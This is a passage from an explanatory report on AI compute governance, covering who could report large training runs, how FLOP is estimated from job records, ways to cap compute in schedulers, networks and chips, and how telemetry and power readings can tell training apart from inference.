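A cloud company that operates the scheduler for its customers has much more to report, because it holds both the contracts and the job records. It can also suspend a customer.

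The market is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It also found that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. A duty on those five companies would cover most of the computing that these two leading developers use.

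It is hard to say who the operator is. Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky*, a guide from November 2026, shows how to set up Slurm on Azure's managed Kubernetes service. In this setup, Microsoft operates the orchestrator, but the customer runs Slurm and has the job records. A law that applied only to "the operator of the scheduler" would exempt Microsoft and leave the customer to report on itself.

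Some companies train models on chips they own and control the scheduling software themselves. Google and Meta are the clearest cases, since both have AI laboratories and enormous numbers of chips. Laws are easy to apply to such companies because they are large and well known, and already have duties as developers under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They also have all the information that a regulator could want. But they have no cloud contract or invoice to compare with their job records, so requiring them to keep logs would only give the regulator another statement from the company itself.

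Google is the extreme case because, when its own staff use the chips it designs, it also owns the machines and writes and operates the scheduler. It holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that runs on its own chip designs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google-designed chips that Google owns therefore provide nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute, and a rule that worked through Nvidia's software or hardware would miss all of it.

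Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This includes the chips they rent to others, so a duty on these five companies would cover much of the cloud market as well as their own training. All five are American, so US law could reach them directly. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a small share but still a lot of chips, and a US duty on owners would not cover them.

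A duty on owners would also cover much computing unrelated to frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Much of that went to inference and research. A regulator would have to set a minimum size for reporting, or else look for the few runs that matter among records of millions of ordinary jobs.

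Even so, chip ownership is less concentrated than chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading AI processors. These positions are also hard to challenge, because a rival needs years and tens of billions of dollars to build a factory. A chip owner's position is weaker, because a developer with enough money can buy its own chips. The maker of an open-source scheduler has the weakest position, because rivals can start with a free copy of its product.

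The duty to report therefore fits best with whoever owns the chips. An owner that rents out chips could report the customer and the capacity. If the customer runs its own scheduler, the owner could make access to the customer's job records a condition of the contract. The customer would object, but it could not avoid the condition by changing its software. Nvidia's role would be to supply a standard way to export the records from Slurm. If the owner uses the chips itself, the regulator would need evidence from outside the company's own logs.

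## Counting a run's compute from job records, and capping it

Job records, whoever supplies them, measure a training run in chips and hours, but the legal thresholds are in FLOP. To convert chip-hours to FLOP, a regulator has to know how many operations per second the chips actually performed, which the records do not show. A scheduler enforcing a cap would have the same problem, because it can count GPU-hours but not operations.

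Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers can probably work out how much compute a job used from data they already hold, such as billing records and basic technical readings, without looking at the customer's code. This works for a rough estimate, but a rough estimate can put a run that is close to a threshold on the wrong side of it.

### Two formulas

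The estimate from records multiplies four numbers:

**FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. In language model training it is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues.

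The other estimate uses the model and ignores the hardware:

**FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones. The formula also leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the texts, which matters little unless most of the training uses very long texts.

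The second estimate depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, which many developers keep secret. The first suits regulators better because a compute provider already knows the number and type of chips and how many hours they ran. Erben and colleagues recommend it as the main method for that reason. It also works for any training technique, provided the work runs on chips that the developer controls.

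### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its Llama 3 family, to try both formulas. Training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to Meta's model card, which is reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. If every chip had run at that speed throughout, the total would be 30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14, or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold of 10^26.

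Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, then by six, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. By this count, the run used nearly four times the EU's compute threshold but well under half of California's.

| Method | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 8-bit peak speed, all the time | 2.2 × 10^26 |
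| Records | 16-bit peak speed, all the time | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Records | 20–60% utilisation | 2.2–6.6 × 10^25 |
| Records | 38–43% utilisation, as Meta reported | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 |
| Model | Simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Model | Detailed count, including long texts | 4.06 × 10^25 |

Most of the gap disappears once the records estimate includes Meta's utilisation figures. Lost time probably explains some of the rest. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so up to a tenth of the GPU-hours may have produced nothing. With 41% utilisation and a tenth of the time lost, the records estimate is 4.1 × 10^25, close to the detailed count.

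An inspector who knew only the usual range of utilisation would still have put Llama on the correct side of both thresholds, but could not have told from job records alone whether Apertus exceeded the EU's. Apertus used 6 million GPU-hours on chips with about the same peak speed, which comes to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at peak, or about twice the EU's threshold. At 20–60% utilisation, the total would be between 4.3 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. The true figure was 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

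Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both estimates. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough data, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The researchers propose using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which reduces the typical error to about 20%. A much larger gap would be a reason to investigate, because the developer may have left something out.

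This check is weaker than it looks, because developers usually calculate utilisation using the model's size. NVIDIA's instructions define it as the number of operations the model needs for each training step, divided by the number the chips could have done during that step. A developer that halves the reported size of its model therefore halves its reported utilisation, and the two estimates still agree. The regulator would see only low utilisation, and 20% is within the normal range.

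Utilisation figures would have to come from a source other than the developer. One prototype, described in *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, estimates training FLOP from power readings, live utilisation data and the amount of data that chips send each other. The test machine had two V100s, an older Nvidia chip, so the method is far from proven on a cluster of 16,000 chips. The H100 also has built-in counters that track its operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the chip's firmware.

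### What belongs in the total

**Number precision.** An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer that switches to 8 bits can reach a compute threshold in half the GPU-hours. Slurm has no field for the number format. If jobs with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format, which may overstate the total. For a run like Llama's, it would double an estimate that was already too high.

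Precision also affects thresholds based on cluster size. President Biden's revoked executive order included one for clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed in 16-bit format, but only about 51,000 reach it in 8-bit. Such thresholds do avoid the problem of utilisation, because they depend only on the chips' maximum speed.

**Restarts.** Job records include the hours a run spends repeating work after a crash, which the model formula leaves out. The difference is usually small. In Meta's run, software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures lowered utilisation by about 1%.

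**Failed and experimental runs.** Before the main run, Meta trained many small models to choose the size of the large one, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP on each. Developers also abandon larger runs that go wrong. Erben and colleagues would count only the run that produced the final model. Adding up all the jobs on a developer's account would include the failed and experimental runs too, so someone has to sort the jobs, and only the developer's staff know which ones led to the final model.

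In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the model makes ten attempts and trains on one, generating them takes about 20 operations per parameter for every six of training, so a formula that includes only the training tokens misses most of the compute.

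The gap was much wider for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the state of the model at the time and were of little use for training any other model. Some other methods add very little compute. When Ai2 trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, that stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the total.

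Job records include the chips that generate attempts if those chips are in the same cluster. But generating text usually achieves lower utilisation than training, so assuming 40% utilisation for every chip would overstate the compute.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it, because anyone can reuse the text and nobody can reliably tell which model produced it. However, recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute. The same job might therefore count or not, depending on how the Commission interprets the Act and what the developer later does with the text. If the developer bought the text from another company's model, the developer's job records would not include the compute used to generate it.

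To keep the paperwork manageable, the study would let developers skip the details of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total. The estimates have an error of about that size anyway.

Even an exact count of compute would not catch every model of concern. A 2025 RAND study used game theory to examine how to detect large training runs in the cloud. According to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the study recommends combining compute-based detection with other methods, such as know-your-customer checks. The survey also lists four gaps in compute thresholds that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after training it below the threshold, or give the finished model more compute when it answers questions. California's threshold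 includes compute used for later fine-tuning, which narrows the first gap, but only if someone connects the fine-tuning job to the original model.

### From a threshold to a cap

Neither the EU nor California forbids training above its threshold. A cap would need a stricter rule, for example that nobody may pass 10^25 FLOP without registering first. The operator would then have to convert 10^25 FLOP into a number of GPU-hours that the scheduler can enforce.

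At the 16-bit peak speed of an H100, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million GPU-hours, and at 40% utilisation it takes 7.0 million. A cap of 2.8 million GPU-hours would prevent any 16-bit run from passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it would stop an ordinary run, at 40% utilisation, after only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have stopped Apertus less than halfway through training, although the full run stayed below the threshold.

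The looser cap of 7.0 million GPU-hours would have let Apertus finish, but it would also allow some runs that break the rule. A team with 60% utilisation could reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP before the scheduler stopped it, and a team using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation could reach 2.0 × 10^25. No cap on GPU-hours avoids both stopping compliant runs and allowing violations, because the scheduler counts only hours, and the same number of hours can produce different amounts of compute.

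The same happens at California's threshold, where the safe cap is 28 million H100-hours. Llama 3.1 405B would have reached that cap at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with about 90% of its training done.

Using the lower number (2.8 million GPU-hours) as a warning and the higher one (7.0 million) as a cap would give the regulator time to check a developer's explanation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without access to the customer's data or code. A developer that received a warning could explain its utilisation and number format while training continued. On 4,096 chips, a run would take about six weeks to get from the warning to the cap.

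### Quotas in Slurm and Kubernetes

Slurm can enforce such a cap with its limit on accumulated GPU-minutes. The operator gives the run its own account and sets the limit to 421 million GPU-minutes (7.0 million GPU-hours). Slurm adds up the GPU-minutes used by all past and current jobs in the account. When the total reaches the limit, Slurm ends the running jobs and starts no new ones. Because the total belongs to the account, the limit would also cover a chain of jobs like the one that trained Apertus.

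But Slurm's designers built this limit to share a cluster fairly among its users, so by default past use counts for less over time. With the default half-life of seven days, a GPU-hour counts as half after one week and a quarter after two, and a steady run never counts as more than about ten days of use. For 4,096 chips, that is about 1 million GPU-hours, so a cap of 7.0 million would never stop the run. Only a run on about 29,000 chips or more would reach the cap. The operator therefore has to turn the decay off, and an inspector has to check that it stays off.

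Slurm can also be set to start a job only if the account has enough GPU-hours left for the job to run to its time limit. With 24-hour jobs, the last one would then finish and save its progress instead of being cut off, and the next would not start. If the operator instead let the last job overrun the cap, a job on 4,096 chips would add at most 98,304 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the limit. The uncertainty about utilisation is much larger, so there is little reason to end a job abruptly for the sake of accuracy.

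Kubernetes quotas instead limit the number of chips that pods in a namespace (a section of a cluster with its own users and permissions) can request at one time. If a team with a quota of 4,096 chips is using them all and asks for eight more, the API server rejects the request. With the add-on Kueue, the job waits until enough chips within its quota are free. Neither adds up hours, so a team could use all 4,096 chips for a year, or 36 million GPU-hours, without exceeding the quota. To guarantee that the team uses less than 7.0 million GPU-hours in a year with a quota alone, the operator would have to limit it to about 800 chips. Capping total compute directly in Kubernetes therefore requires an extra program that adds up the running time of every pod and rejects new pods when the total is too high.

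These limits apply only within one cluster or a group of clusters under one operator. If a developer moves to another provider, its compute count restarts at zero unless someone combines the totals. Unrecorded work also does not count towards the cap.

### Approval tokens

A scheduler can also enforce a cap by refusing every large job unless the developer presents an approval. The approval could be a token, a short file that a regulator signs digitally. It would name the developer, the cluster, a number of GPU-hours and an expiry date. A submit plugin would check the token in Slurm, and an admission service would check it in Kubernetes. The cluster can verify the signature with a stored public key, without contacting the regulator, so the check takes a tiny fraction of a second and would not hold up the queue as an internet lookup might.

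The operator would also have to deduct each job from the token's balance. Otherwise a developer could use one approval for any number of jobs. Even with deductions, a developer could use the same token on two clusters if their operators did not compare balances. A token, like a registration number, cannot prove that the job is the approved one.

An operator could already use ordinary software to require a regulator's signature before a large run starts. Some proposals would require signatures from several parties, much as two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of multi-party signing and rates it speculative. Designers of such a system would have to decide who holds the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens if a signatory does not respond.

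Tokens in a scheduler limit compute only if the operator leaves the check in place. Petrie, a researcher on chip security, has designed a version built into the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When an allowance runs out, its circuit would block an essential part of the chip until a new signed licence arrives. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. RAND has described a milder version, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its speed.

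No such chip exists. One estimate in the survey is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. Until then, a cap has to rely on software or on the network between the machines.

### Limits in the network

A network cap limits how much data groups of chips can send each other, without counting their operations. In training across many machines, each group uses different data to calculate how the parameters should change, and the groups must exchange these changes, called gradients, after every step. In inference, each group answers its own users' questions and needs almost no data from the others. A tight enough cap should therefore block large training runs without affecting inference.

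*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in data traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes, and a group of chips training the model would have to send and receive them roughly every ten seconds, or about 260 gigabytes per second in total. A group of 72 chips doing inference would produce about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending the gradients once would take more than two weeks.

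A test of the proposed 1 MB/s limit on traffic between machines used two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training two small language models produced 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic, while answering text questions produced about 10 KB/s. Generating images came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 0.7 MB/s. The only inference activity to exceed the limit was loading the model onto the chips at the start, which an operator could allow as an exception.

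The more important test used DiLoCo, a low-communication training method. Each machine trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging results, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, and the monitoring software raised an alert. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would have spread those 100 gigabytes over about 28 hours, a serious delay for a small model. The delay grows with the number of parameters.

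These results support the principle, but they come from only four chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge this, and they also call their version trivial to fake, because the monitoring software runs on the machines of the company it is meant to check. They did not test reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference with a little training. As reinforcement learning takes up more of developers' compute, a limit that only blocks gradient exchange in conventional training becomes less useful.

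Studies of larger systems suggest that one limit would not suit every cluster. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) analysed training and inference on up to 4,096 GPUs. Changes in network speed barely affected some jobs, while others slowed sharply past a point that varied a lot between jobs.

Inference on the largest models also needs fast links inside each group of chips. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of 70 H100s, and those chips have to exchange data constantly. The limit therefore has to apply between groups of perhaps a hundred chips, so a developer could still train a smaller model inside one group.

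An earlier request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, raised the idea of limiting chips' communication outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second. That limit is a thousand times looser than the one in the 2026 test. It would have slowed the ordinary training runs in that test to between a third and a half of their speed, and it would not have affected DiLoCo. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

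A network limit is harder than a scheduler quota for a customer renting bare machines to bypass, because the customer can replace the scheduler but the provider usually still controls the switches that connect the machines. Its large drawback is that it can't cap a run's total compute. The limit makes a cluster almost useless for large training runs, so a permitted run has to use a cluster without it, where training can continue for as long as the owner likes. A network limit therefore suits a data centre whose owner has promised to do only inference, but it would not help a regulator hold a permitted run to 10^25 FLOP.

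### Who can lift a cap, and what a wrong stop costs

| Cap | What it limits | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm limit on GPU-minutes | GPU-hours in an account | Slurm's administrator |
| Kubernetes quota | Chips in use at one time | The cluster's administrator |
| Approval token | GPU-hours in an approved run | Whoever signs the tokens, or an administrator who removes the check |
| Network limit | Data sent between groups of chips | Whoever configures the switches |
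| Allowance in the chip | Work done by each chip | Whoever holds the signing keys |

In Slurm, an administrator can raise a limit with one command. If the developer owns the cluster, that administrator is its employee, so the cap is in effect a promise by the developer. At a cloud company, the administrator works for a business that earns money from every extra GPU-hour. Both arrangements still have some value. Cloud companies, for example, already suspend customers who break their rules. But a regulator relying on either arrangement would need to find out promptly about any change to the limit.

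Having a government hold the keys solves that problem, but a government able to switch off chips in other countries would have enormous power over them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would refuse such an arrangement. Some proposals would require a majority of several governments to agree before switching off a chip. Nobody has worked out the details, and the group might be slow to correct a mistake.

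The harm from a mistaken stop depends mainly on how the run is stopped and for how long. Maintenance alone interrupted Llama 3's training at least once a day, so an hour-long stop that lets the program save its progress would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary interruption. An abrupt stop loses the work done since the last save and makes thousands of chips cut their power use at the same moment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that such events caused power swings of tens of megawatts, which strained the power grid.

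When a cap halts a run, waiting for a decision on an appeal costs the developer more than the stop itself. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs provides about 393,000 GPU-hours a day. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, each idle day costs nearly $800,000, and a two-week review would cost about $11 million. The developer might also lose a reservation or fall behind a competitor. Either the regulator would therefore need staff who could answer an appeal within hours, including at weekends, or the developer would need permission to continue during the appeal. The second option is cheaper, but it weakens the cap, because a developer close to the end of its run could finish before the regulator ruled.

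Wrongly stopping an inference job can do more harm than wrongly stopping a training job, because a hospital or bank that relies on the model may need an answer immediately. Slurm's limit applies to every job in an account, so if a developer trains a model and serves customers from the same account, reaching the limit could stop both at once. Separate accounts would prevent this if the operator could tell which jobs belonged in each.

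## Telling training apart from other work

An operator that wants to cap training without interrupting inference has to know which jobs are training. The job record has no field for a job's purpose. Workload classification is an attempt to infer the purpose from physical readings such as power draw and memory use. Studies from 2026 found the method accurate for undisguised work, but their largest tests on real hardware used eight chips at a time.

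### Joining the job record to physical readings

Telemetry, the routine readings from chips and machines, is labelled by machine and time, so an operator can match it to the Slurm record of the job that was running there. A 24-hour job on 4,096 chips, with nine readings per chip per second, would produce about 3.2 billion readings, but a classifier needs only short samples of them.

The job record shows which customer is using the machines and for how many hours, but not for what purpose. Physical readings can help identify the purpose. They might show, for example, that 512 machines speed up and slow down together, though not who is using them. Heim and colleagues treat billing data as an upper limit on the compute of any single run. Readings could lower that limit by showing when training stopped, such as after the first ten days of a month's rental.

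Compute providers already collect much of this data. They record power and network readings to keep their clusters working, and some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and learned that companies often use such readings to understand customers' work and improve their services. Providers do not normally inspect customers' code or data. If a customer rents bare machines, the provider may have no software on them to read the chips' own sensors, but it can still measure power and network traffic from outside.

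Heim and colleagues suggest starting with the few customers whose chips and network could train a frontier model, so a provider would not have to classify every job. The provider would ask these customers what they intend to run, compare the readings with their answers, and investigate when the result is unclear. In Slurm, a submit plugin could request this information when the user submits the job.

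### What training looks like from outside

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of data in the forward pass. The backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, and the weight update makes the changes. Inference consists only of forward passes.

Training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because training adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this a fundamental constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, because the extra arithmetic consumes energy. But a power meter doesn't measure how much text a chip processes, and a chip that reads three times as much text without training can use the same energy.

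A classifier has to look at how a chip's readings change over time, because a single snapshot is not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio was in the range typical of training. Reading a user's prompt was especially similar to training because the chip processes many words at once. Generating an answer is easier to distinguish because the chip spends more of its time waiting for memory.

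According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the weight update is the clearest sign of training in a single chip's power draw. During the update, the chip mostly moves data instead of calculating, so its power draw dips briefly. Inference has no such stage because it leaves the weights unchanged.

When a large cluster trains a model, its chips pause at almost the same moment to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for steadier data-centre power supplies, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% during the pause. Inference is less regular because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of power capacity to spare because its peaks were simultaneous, compared with about 21%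 for inference.

These swings are large enough to appear on the electricity grid. A year of grid measurements by the US power company Dominion contained a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 hertz). *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) discusses this cycle as an example of the swings that synchronised AI training can cause, and says it at first looked like a fault in the grid's stability.

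### Readings from the chip itself

Researchers were classifying jobs from chip readings before regulators took an interest. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) published monitoring logs from a working university cluster so that others could study how to run such systems better. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then presented a public challenge with 3,430 labelled jobs from that cluster. Contestants had to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training from one minute of data on seven chip measurements.

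The best method that Tang and colleagues tried classified about 93% of jobs correctly using a minute of data from the middle of each job. Its accuracy fell to about 82% when it used the first minute instead, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in similar ways. Every labelled job in the challenge was a training job, so the results could not show whether the method would distinguish training from inference.

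Rahman and Tajdari addressed that question in June 2026. They used nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides on ordinary chips:

- how busy the chip and its memory are, and how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the chip and its memory
- the data that the chip sends to and receives from the rest of the machine

The readings, taken once a second, do not measurably slow the job. Another research group used a more detailed tool that makes a program take at least 13 times as long, so no provider could leave it running.

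The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. They built a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It correctly separated training from everything else in 98.2% of 30-second samples and was almost as accurate with five-second samples.

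The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier trained on data from eight chip models and tested on the ninth was more than 99% accurate, whichever model was left out. Providers buy new chips every year and could not wait for researchers to study each one. Accuracy was much worse when the classifier was trained on a single consumer chip, so a regulator would need examples from a range of hardware.

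### A sensor on the power cable

The nine readings come from software on the machine, which its owner controls. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp tested a sensor that an inspector could own instead. They clamped it around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second.

They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. On models it had not seen before, the classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate. Accuracy was still about 95% with one in every 256 readings, so the sensor did not need to be so fast.

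All the inference recordings came from the stage in which a model reads a prompt, which is the part of inference most similar to training. The study did not test the generation of answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's running time.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later applied two of the published classifiers to a small language model on the same type of chip and found that they did not transfer well. One misclassified every sample of prompt reading as training. The other misclassified only 2.4% of those samples but completely missed one of the disguised training runs.

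Kimpson proposes a different test. The operator declares what it will run, an inspector records the electrical current during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. The inspector needs no examples of forbidden work to build the monitor. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the monitor found all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds.

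The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during that half-hour, though with so little data the true rate on a busy chip could be as high as six an hour.

The monitor also depends on complete recordings of the permitted work. With one incomplete set, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Kimpson recommends testing such monitors regularly with known training. A cloud company serving hundreds of models would have to record them all. One day of recordings would not be enough, because the same work looked somewhat different on other days.

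An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing undeclared work. The alarm stayed on almost continuously during ordinary non-AI work that was not in the declaration. A provider that lets customers run anything could not use the monitor, but it might suit a data centre whose owner has promised to run only inference.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a sensor on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether one meter could detect training across a facility. They simulated the facility's power draw because they had no recordings from a real one. One main job used 90% of the power available for AI work, and smaller training jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half.

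The detector looks for a regular rise and fall in power about once a second. The rhythm of a real run drifts, for instance when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the detector tracks it as it changes. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm found 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% with moderate drift.

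The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Many ordinary electricity meters report much less often, so an inspector would probably have to install a new one.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre that did nothing wrong would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results over a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

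The detector responds to a rhythm, and large batches of inference and some non-AI programs can produce a similar one. Even the power controller on an A100 chip produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, a range that includes the 0.40 hertz in Dominion's grid data. The controllers of thousands of chips would probably not stay in step, so this signal should be weaker in a large cluster. An inspector would still need to learn each building's normal rhythms before treating an alarm as evidence.

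The reliability of the 96% figure depends on the simulation. Its training half uses a model that Ko and Zhu developed to study the power grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They drew on published research because the newest kinds of data centre had not released measurements. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms. Operators may also smooth out power swings to protect the grid, which would weaken the signal at the meter.

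### Detection rates for disguised training

All four studies also tested training that the researchers had deliberately disguised.

| Study | Readings | Test | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in, up to eight chips | Disguises already in the classifier's examples | 100% |
| | | New disguises on several chips | 99.6–100% |
| | | Hardest new disguises | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, one chip | Three of four new disguises | At least 99% |
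| | | The fourth | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Current, one chip | Five groups of disguises | At least 99.9% of samples |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | Hardest disguise, over five minutes | 27% |
| | | Hardest disguise, over a day | 87% |

The lowest rate for built-in readings, 43%, is for a developer that knows exactly how the classifier works. Once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the classifier's data, it caught that disguise every time. A regulator would therefore have to keep looking for new disguises and updating its classifier, as antivirus companies do. It would also have good reason to keep the current version secret.

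Inspectors also benefit from having more time to observe. A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so a disguise that usually works for five minutes may still fail within a day. But 13% of the simulated runs with the hardest disguise escaped detection for the full day, and for some of them the evidence was not growing, so longer observation with the same test would not have helped.

Disguises also slow training down. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp measured cut its speed by 28% to 69%. The hardest one in the facility study required 93% more compute to reach the same result, although this figure comes from a tiny model and could be different for a frontier model. The extra compute shows up in the job record, so a disguise that makes a developer's readings look more innocent can also make its job records look more suspicious. If Meta had needed 93% more compute for Llama 3.1 405B, the run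 would have taken about 60 million GPU-hours instead of 31 million.

### Why most flags could be false

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.9%, meaning that their classifier flagged 98.9% of training. Its false-alarm rate, the share of other work that it flagged by mistake, was 3.06%. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are training:

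| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other work | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |

The classifier would flag 402 jobs, but only 99 would be training, and most of those would probably be too small to matter to a regulator. The provider would have to investigate the other 303 jobs too. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given what could happen to a customer whom a provider wrongly reported.

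Using the job record to filter by chip count can remove most of these false flags before anyone looks at the readings. Suppose that 150 of the 10,000 jobs used more than 1,000 chips, and that 50 of these were training. At the same error rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 49 of the large jobs and wrongly flag about three. Checking 52 jobs is manageable, and 94% of the flags would be right. This assumes that the error rates also apply to jobs on thousands of chips, which these studies did not test.

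The provider could also require stronger evidence before flagging a job. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each sample a probability of being training. A provider can raise the cut-off to protect customers from false alarms, but it would then miss more training. A regulator worried about secret training can lower the cut-off.

The example applies the error rates to whole jobs, but the researchers measured them on 30-second samples. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a 24-hour job that does no training would have about 88 of its 2,880 samples flagged, so flagging a job for a single sample would flag nearly every long job. Requiring most of a job's samples to look like training would remove nearly all false flags if the errors were random. They may not be, because some kinds of work consistently resemble training. For example, a machine that only reads prompts could set off a poorly fitted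 classifier all day.

### From eight chips to a frontier run

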